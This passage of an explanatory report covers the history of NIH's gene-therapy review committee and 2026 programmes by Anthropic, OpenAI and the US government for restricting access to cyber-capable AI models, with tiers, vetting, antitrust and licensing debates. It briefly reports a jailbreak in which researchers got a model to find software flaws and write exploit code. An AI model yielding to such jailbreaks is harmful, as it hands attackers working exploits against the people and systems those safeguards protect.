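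The risks to patients were real, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already responsible for them and had legal authority to approve these trials. Researchers therefore faced two federal reviews. In July 1996 NIH's director proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approval to the FDA. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) set out the plan formally that November, but the committee survived. After Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999, the committee gained stronger oversight powers, according to the journalist Melinda Young.

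In 2014 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended that the committee review only exceptional trials. NIH's *Revised Review Process for Human Gene Transfer Protocols* (2022) attributes the resulting change to decades of experience with the technology. In August 2018 NIH proposed ending the committee's review of individual trials and stopped requiring researchers to submit trials to it, according to WCG, a clinical-trials company. The final notice of April 2019 said the reviews and reports duplicated those that other regulators already required (NIH 2019).

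The committee stopped reviewing gene-therapy trials after 44 years, but researchers still needed permission from the FDA and a local review board. The change removed a duplicate review, but outsiders lost the public review of individual trials and, as Young reports, a national database of gene-therapy studies.

NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and asked it to advise on new biotechnologies in general. NIH described this as a return towards the committee's original mandate as a public forum for science, safety and ethics. That description is broader than the request in the 1974 letter, which covered work on hazards and laboratory guidelines and did not mention ethics.

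The guidelines also remained, and NIH was still amending them in April 2024 (NIH 2024). The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists the duties of a scientist in charge of recombinant DNA work. Cloning DNA in *E. coli* K-12 is still exempt from the guidelines, unless the DNA comes from an organism in the two most dangerous risk groups.

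## Company programmes for restricted AI models

In 2026 two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, began giving selected computer-security teams models and features that they withheld from the public. Anthropic started in April with about 50 organisations, and by October it had an open-ended application system that also covered future models. By contrast, an earlier OpenAI experiment ended with the company giving the model away.

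### GPT-2, held back for nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible passages of English, but published only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August, and in November it released the full model, about twelve times the size of the first. By then two researchers outside the company had released a copy of similar size.

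In the competition-policy publication ProMarket, Madhavi Singh treats GPT-2 as a case of "crying wolf", because the large-scale harms OpenAI feared never happened. OpenAI's forecast looks too gloomy in hindsight, but in 2019 it had to guess how people might misuse fluent text. A company can test whether a model finds software flaws before releasing it, so it doesn't have to rely on the same kind of guess.

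OpenAI lost control over GPT-2 once anyone could download the model. The restricted models of 2026 run on the companies' own servers or those of cloud partners, so the companies can widen access and later restrict it again.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a new model called Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

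Anthropic expected other developers to reach Mythos Preview's level soon, perhaps including some who would not be careful about how people used their models. It wanted defenders to fix as much as possible before then. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to release equally capable models eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

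The announcement named twelve organisations: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking company Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 others, which Anthropic did not name, also got access because they built or maintained critical software.

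Anthropic offered the group up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After using the credits, members would pay $25 for every million *tokens* (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A job that read 10 million tokens of code and wrote 1 million would cost $375. Many small security firms could have paid that, but they had no access because Anthropic had not selected them.

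The project had no end date. Anthropic expected it to "continue for many months" and thought the wider defensive work might take years. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days, by 6 July. It also suggested that, in the medium term, an independent body with public and private members "might be the ideal home" for such work.

Members initially worked under confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic said they had asked for. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reports that Anthropic later loosened the agreements so that members could share findings with other companies, regulators and the public. Around the same time, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that no organisation "should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. The looser terms benefited outsiders, though members still chose what to share.

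### A larger group and a public version

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many worked in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Considering how much harm an attack could do is a sensible way to pick the first 200 members. But Anthropic made the estimates itself and did not publish them for individual organisations, so a rejected company could not check its own.

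Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

In the June announcement, Anthropic also wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and the new restricted model, Mythos 5, were the same model with different safeguards.

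The two statements can be reconciled. Anthropic had not solved the hard problem of telling a defender's request from an attacker's, but Fable 5 mostly avoided it by passing risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that this would also divert some legitimate security work.

The US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models, but Mythos 5 was available again by August. That month Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, its tool for scanning a company's own code, and started working with security companies to build the model into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that access through these products is much safer than direct access. A customer receives a suggested patch or an alert but cannot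 tell the model to write an attack.

### Three tiers with no end date

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security professionals fewer blocks on the company's less restricted models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the new version has three tiers, all of which include Mythos and "new models moving forward". Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2 to all three.

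The table gives the main terms in early December, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing attack code | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
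| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also a qualified testing team and background checks | Also authority to test such systems, and a need the Red Team tier does not meet |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Most members must let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can look for abuse. They must also secure their accounts, with stricter requirements in the higher tiers. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

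A security firm can support a Red Team application by showing that it is a CVE Numbering Authority, is a full member of FIRST or has recently found a flaw that received a CVE number. Approval from older gatekeepers therefore helps a firm win approval from a newer one. A small firm without such credentials can still get in, as newcomers can with the Linux distributors' list, but it needs at least a year in business, two certified testers and proof of recent work.

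The original Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models. A new applicant has to explain exactly what it cannot do in the tier below, and running critical infrastructure does not qualify it by itself. OSHA gave UL a similar advantage in 1988 by recognising it temporarily while rival laboratories had to apply.

Anthropic's rules include no appeal process. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days and keeps any lower tier of access it has earned. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Reapplying may work well for a firm that forgot a certificate, but it is a poor remedy for a firm that thinks Anthropic misjudged it, because Anthropic also decides the new application.

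The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed possible reasons for refusal, such as serving mostly military, intelligence or police customers, or working in a country whose government could compel access. By early December the list was no longer on the page, although Anthropic may have moved it elsewhere. Applicants need such a list to know which objection to answer.

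### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had started its own programme two months before Glasswing. On 5 February, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a pilot in which people could verify their identity to use OpenAI's models for riskier security work. A separate, invitation-only level offered more permissive models. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits.

The pilot dealt with a problem that Fable 5 later avoided. An owner and a thief could use the same words to ask for the flaws in a piece of code, so OpenAI tried to learn more about the person asking.

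A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered the most trusted members GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria for access and increasingly automatic checks.

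By May OpenAI had three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write code to exploit the flaw. Verified defenders could get that code to test their own repairs. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to defenders of critical infrastructure, would try the attack on a live system. OpenAI did not expect this version to be much more capable than the ordinary one, only to refuse fewer requests.

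The public could therefore use the same basic model as the insiders, though their version refused more requests. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld Mythos from the public completely for its first nine weeks. The two companies' arrangements became much more alike after Fable 5 came out.

OpenAI now runs the programme under the name Daybreak, as OpenAI explains in its troubleshooting guide. Individuals and organisations can apply for the Blue tier, but only organisations can apply for Red. The tiers give different treatment to different models, according to OpenAI:

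| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Access for independent researchers has narrowed in one respect. In May a verified individual got fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best general model. By the end of November the newest models required Red, which an independent researcher could not apply for. This change fits badly with OpenAI's argument in April against deciding centrally who may defend themselves, though the company may have good reasons for it, since the newer models are presumably more dangerous.

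OpenAI's criteria also leave room for judgement. They include an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours well-known firms. Buying OpenAI's products does not guarantee a place. Members can contact support if the model blocks a clearly defensive request, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, sets out no way to appeal a rejection.

### More flaws than people could fix

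Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days. The update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. One member, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 flaws, including 400 serious ones. Anthropic did not give the total number that members had fixed, and it withheld most details of the flaws so that attackers could not use them.

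The update arguably kept the promise to report, but only in a thin form. Anthropic called it "initial" and does not appear to have published a fuller account of members' work by the July deadline. It did create a public dashboard for a separate effort, in which it used Mythos and other Claude models to scan open-source software. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had recorded these totals:

| Stage | Number of findings |
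|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that developers may never think worth fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to developers without outside review, sometimes at the developers' request.

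Developers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. In May the share for serious flaws was 14% (75 of 530), which Anthropic attributed partly to how recently it had reported them. Some volunteers had asked Anthropic to slow down so they had more time to write patches. The number of patched flaws should keep rising because many of the reports are recent, but the delay in repairs clearly comes after flaws are found.

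Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, checked the published records in late summer. He found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the software's developers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed 202. Part of that gap may exist because Anthropic waits before publishing a flaw's details.

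Between Garrity's check and November, the number of possible flaws rose by 11,813 and the number of patched ones by 208. Anthropic also lowered three totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The correction supports Garrity's suspicion that nobody had checked the figures closely enough. It also shows why publishing them is useful. Anthropic has not published figures in the same detail for Glasswing members.

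Companies can patch their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, customers used a publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. OpenAI reported in April that its own scanning product, Codex Security, had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. That figure does not cover Trusted Access, for which OpenAI has given no comparable results.

The restricted model still seems to have helped some members a lot. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But for a project run by two volunteers, a better tool for finding flaws may mainly add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed.

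In October, six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It then announced a "long-term commitment" to security work, starting with critical infrastructure and open-source software.

### An independent body for repairs

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June. It is the nearest thing to the independent body that Anthropic had suggested. Its founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several banks and security companies. Akrites coordinates patches for important open-source software and can maintain packages that nobody else looks after.

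Akrites does not decide who may use Mythos or any other restricted model. The companies that do decide help fund and staff it, so it is not very independent of them. Organisations can take part if they contribute engineers or money, and the work is confidential. In those respects, Akrites resembles an advance-notice club more than a neutral referee. No independent body had taken over decisions about access by early December.

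### The antitrust argument

Singh argues that Glasswing may break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. First, some of the world's most powerful companies were privately sharing technical information and "best practices", which could lead them to act alike and shut out competitors. Second, the group might be refusing to deal with outsiders. Google and the security company CrowdStrike could use Mythos to secure their products while their smaller rivals could not.

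The second part depends on who chose the members. A company is usually largely free to choose its customers, so if Anthropic alone picked them, the arrangement is hard to call a joint boycott. If Google or CrowdStrike helped keep a competitor out, the case would look more like *Hydrolevel*, in which a manufacturer's executive helped turn a safety body against a rival. Singh does not show that this happened. Mozilla's access also weakens her browser example, since Firefox competes directly with Google's Chrome.

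The concern about shared information is harder to dismiss, because members agreed to exchange it. Anthropic's looser confidentiality terms eased this concern, since insiders gain less of an advantage from practices that everyone can read.

Singh's modest remedy is a *business review letter*, which companies can request from the Justice Department to learn whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter could have limited what members shared, what they used the model for and how long they had exclusive access. The department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could work together. A letter does not rule out a later lawsuit, but if the group had requested one, someone outside it would have reviewed the group's terms near the start.

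### Who had to wait

Smaller security companies waited 26 weeks, from April to October, before they could apply for Mythos through the new tiers. Some got more limited access earlier. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in August that the security company ArmorCode had joined the verification programme, but it then reduced safeguards only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models.

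The delay mattered most to companies that wanted to sell security products. In August, Anthropic was working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their products. In October, other vendors could register interest in doing the same, but Anthropic was not yet reviewing their applications. By December, it was accepting applications for defensive products whose users could not direct the model. Early partners had a head start in selling products as well as in fixing their own software, as Singh had feared.

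Countries could fall behind too. Gorsky (2026) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* that the known members included American companies, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, but no African government, operator or university. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. African defenders could then face attacks using such models before they had time to prepare.

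Gorsky recommends sharing information with international organisations and negotiating with AI companies, because training specialists and building data centres would take years. Faster access would solve only part of the problem, because people still have to repair the flaws a model finds, and Africa has fewer than 300,000 cybersecurity professionals, according to Gorsky.

Anthropic did not name all the members it added in June, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were African. It said it intended to reach many more countries. Its current rules do not exclude any region by name, and an individual researcher can now apply for Defense Access with a passport and a paid subscription. But Anthropic can still weigh an applicant's legal environment, and the US government helps review applications for the top tier.

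### Caution or marketing

The security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld details and asked people to trust it. Axios noted that selective access let both companies keep dangerous abilities away from attackers while making money from them, at a time when both were considering going public.

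The companies benefited commercially, since a model too powerful to release publicly is attractive to banks, and free credits can turn members into paying customers. That commercial motive doesn't mean the danger was false. Mozilla's patches are public, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, so it is hard to defend the claim that Mythos was no better than its rivals.

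It is fairer to ask whether Anthropic needed to wait. Fable 5 could pass risky questions to a weaker model in June, and perhaps it could have done so in April. Anthropic had said at the launch that it would first try its new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, and nine weeks is not long for that. But outsiders had no good way to judge whether the safeguards were ready, because Anthropic built and tested them and decided when they were good enough.

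The companies' best evidence that they are not acting as a cartel is how quickly access widened, since a cartel trying to protect its members would be unlikely to open up so fast. About 50 organisations could use Mythos in April and roughly 200 in June, and by October anyone who did regular security work could apply.

### What ended and what stayed

The closed group and its free credits were temporary, and the models are too. OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer service on 1 February 2027, and Anthropic has already replaced Mythos Preview several times.

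Both companies still vet users. They check people's identity, sort them into tiers, monitor how they use the models and apply the same system to new releases. Neither has set an end date or said what evidence would persuade it to drop the checks. OpenAI said in May that it expected access to broaden as its checks improved, which would give more people access without ending the vetting.

Members also have reasons to stay. A company that has run background checks, replaced its login system and trained staff on one provider's tools will not want to repeat that work elsewhere, though it is much less work than replacing every radio receiver in the country. Cisco works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so joining one programme does not shut a company out of the other.

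Anthropic's forecast, counted from June, implies that other companies should have models like Mythos Preview between December 2026 and June 2027. That is roughly a reasonable time to reconsider the arrangement, because restricting models of that strength will protect very little if attackers can get one without any checks. Anthropic could still justify vetting for much stronger models, but it would need to make a new case for each one, which its rules don't require.

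## The US government's role in choosing who gets AI models first

At first, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to make that choice with the government. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off two of Anthropic's models. Companies may decline to take part, but critics argue that the threat of another shutdown makes it very hard to refuse.

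### What the order asks for

Executive Order 14409, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary process for *covered frontier models*. These are models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold in a classified test. The process works roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
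2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
3. The developer and the government together select *trusted partners*, the organisations that will get the model early.
4. The developer releases the model to those partners.

In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though Fortune (2026) describes them as a review before launch. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves. If the government took 30 days and the partners then had the model for another 60, the public would wait 90 days without anyone exceeding the 30-day limit. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft in May allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

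The order gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond the aims of secure innovation and safer critical infrastructure. It separately directs officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Those organisations could benefit a great deal, but the order does not guarantee them a place among the partners.

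The order's section on frontier models states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company left off a partner list could not sue under it. Unlike the law that created the 1927 radio commission, the order has no end date.

### The June shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected security teams. On 12 June, the US government issued a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer's access to both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security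 concern.

The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took the concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

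Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over something they could do with an older one. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it says Commerce Department researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

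On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Press reports put the number of partners at around 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), about half as many as had been in Project Glasswing earlier that month. The approved organisations were all American and ran or defended critical infrastructure.

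The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Another reason for lifting the ban, according to Lutnick's letter, was that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

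### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some users. The company had planned to release the new models openly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that it instead began with a small group of partners at the government's request.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that group. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved the partners, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) described the government approving customers one by one. Letting officials reject partners would give them much more control than giving them a list of names.

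The administration reportedly believed that a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. The worry was reasonable, since the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. Sol also found bugs and some building blocks for attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

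OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The preview had lasted 12 days by then.

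The table shows who could use each model from the following dates.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected Glasswing members | Not yet released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 US organisations | Small group of partners |
| 1 July | Public | Approved US organisations | Small group of partners |

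Officials improvised both restrictions before the process in the June order existed. The restrictions are therefore good evidence of what the government could do without that process, but weak evidence of how the finished process works.

### What outlasted the ban

Not all former users of Mythos 5 regained access when the export controls ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore access for its other American partners and its foreign partners. The government therefore still had a say in who could use the model after the legal order that gave it that say had ended, though its influence now apparently depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

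Anthropic also made new commitments to the government. It would give officials expanded early access to models and safeguards when the models advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and lend staff to help test them. It would also report serious jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research. None of these commitments has a stated end date.

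In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws. The June order had called for a body to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, and gave it no role in choosing who could use a model. But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would now need government approval through Gold Eagle.

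A White House official replied that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as reported in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

In early December, Anthropic's published rules described a role for the government only in reviewing applications for the top tier, which suggests that the government's role was by then narrower than CNBC's sources had expected.

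### A finished framework that few people have read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials briefed a handful of technology companies and told them the administration would not publish the framework, Semafor reported.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft in late July and sent back edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune. An official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller developers and those who publish their models were largely left out.

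Companies often comment on rules that will govern them, as electrical laboratories did when OSHA opened their market in 1988. But OSHA published its rule, so a small laboratory could read the same text as UL. A small AI company that has not seen the framework can't tell whether to volunteer a model or what the review would involve. Some people in the industry told Semafor that such companies might not take part for that reason.

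In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. They ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that showing the rules only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. Outsiders can't properly test that warning because the edits are also secret.

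In October two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could remove a useful check, since Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

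### Closed models only

One detail that got out of the August meeting is that the government plans to review only *closed* models, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep on their own systems, and to exempt *open* models, which anyone can download. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes this to people familiar with the discussions. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

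The exemption spares small developers a process they may not have the staff for. But it is odd as a security measure, because a company cannot recall an open model, such as GPT-2, once people have downloaded it. If an open model crossed the government's threshold, only a check before release could keep it from attackers.

An American review also can do little about models from other countries. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test, according to The Next Web. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it "bogged" itself down in rules that other countries ignored. A brief delay could still give defenders time to patch their systems, but they get less time as foreign models catch up.

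### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the government has created a licensing system without calling it one. The government sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets the model early and, in practice, decides when the public can have it. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to a licence. But ten days after the president denied any plan for licensing, the Commerce Department pulled Anthropic's models, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to delay its own.

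Strictly speaking, the export controls did not contradict the order, although Conner calls them a "stark contradiction" of it. The disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. The disclaimer therefore offers companies little protection, because the government can call its review voluntary and still use a separate power against a model.

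Suppose a limited preview would cost a company $100 million in delayed sales, and a shutdown would cost it $500 million. If refusing the preview carries a 10% chance of a shutdown, refusal costs $50 million on average, and the company can reasonably say no. At 40%, refusal costs $200 million on average, and the company will probably agree to the preview. After the Fable 5 ban, any company would have raised its estimate of the chance of a shutdown.

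People with different politics share Conner's view. *What Should Be Done*, a late-June post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration's approach.

In June and July, the US government was a gatekeeper by law for Anthropic, which could not offer its models to foreign nationals without permission. It was a gatekeeper in practice for OpenAI, which waited for clearance it did not formally need. It is less certain that every later release has needed the government's consent, since the rules are secret and a White House official has denied it.

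Conner worries most about political abuse. Officials could secretly give one party's national committee a new model before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. These cases are hypothetical, and Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. If the criteria are secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials were acting for security reasons or retaliating against a company.

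### The case for a quick and partly secret review

The administration's best argument is that it could not wait for Congress. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and within three months companies had released several more powerful models. A voluntary framework took 60 days to write, and officials can revise it without a new law. In June, a Commerce Department spokesman said the department had worked "in just two weeks" to protect security while keeping America's lead in AI.

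Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction" in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. He also warned that its vague criteria for models and partners gave officials broad discretion, which they could use against companies.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) also begins by accepting that a security review before release is reasonable. Governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. There are also good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a published list of alarming results could show attackers what to try.

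But the government can publish the rules and still keep the test questions secret. De Mooy points out that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A company could look up whether its product needed review without learning how the reviewers would test it.

An AI threshold could work similarly, though less neatly. Several laws and bills base theirs on the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and a pending US bill would use 10²⁶, ten times as much. De Mooy thinks such a number is useful only for deciding which models to examine, because better methods and later training can make a model more dangerous without taking it over the threshold.

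De Mooy would also have the review end with automatic permission to release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. The developer would get written reasons for the decision and could appeal to another part of the government. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. Organisations seeking early access would get published criteria, which did not exist for the list of roughly 100 in June. The reasons, figures and criteria would not reveal any test questions.

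Instead, the administration seems to have become more secretive. Days after the order, it reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments. In a letter that the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced on 4 August, five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards. According to CyberScoop, they conceded that the security concerns may have been real, but wrote that even justified interventions could do harm if the process was unpredictable.

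### Countries on the outside

The June ban applied only to foreigners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the ban and the order as signs of *securitisation*, which means presenting an issue as so grave a threat that a small group can decide it without the usual public debate. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but expects securitisation to have three bad results.

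The first problem is that access rules are fragmented. Each company has its own tiers, governments negotiate separately, and nobody has agreed on how much access an independent tester needs. This matters because testers need more access as models become more sophisticated. A shared standard would help them, but it could also give one badly designed rule a much wider effect.

RUSI also warns of exclusion. Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries on the day Trump signed the order, and ten days later it had to cut all of them off. Allies now have more reason to build their own models or use open ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Countries had such plans before June, but the ban made the risk of depending on an American company much easier to see.

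The third danger is capture. RUSI mainly fears that the government will bend the companies to its purposes, because each company bargains alone and wants government contracts. Anthropic was in a particularly weak position to refuse after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The coalition that wrote to Trump had the more usual fear, that the companies would influence the government. Both could happen if a few large companies accept more government control and get better access to officials than their competitors.

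### Putting the power into law

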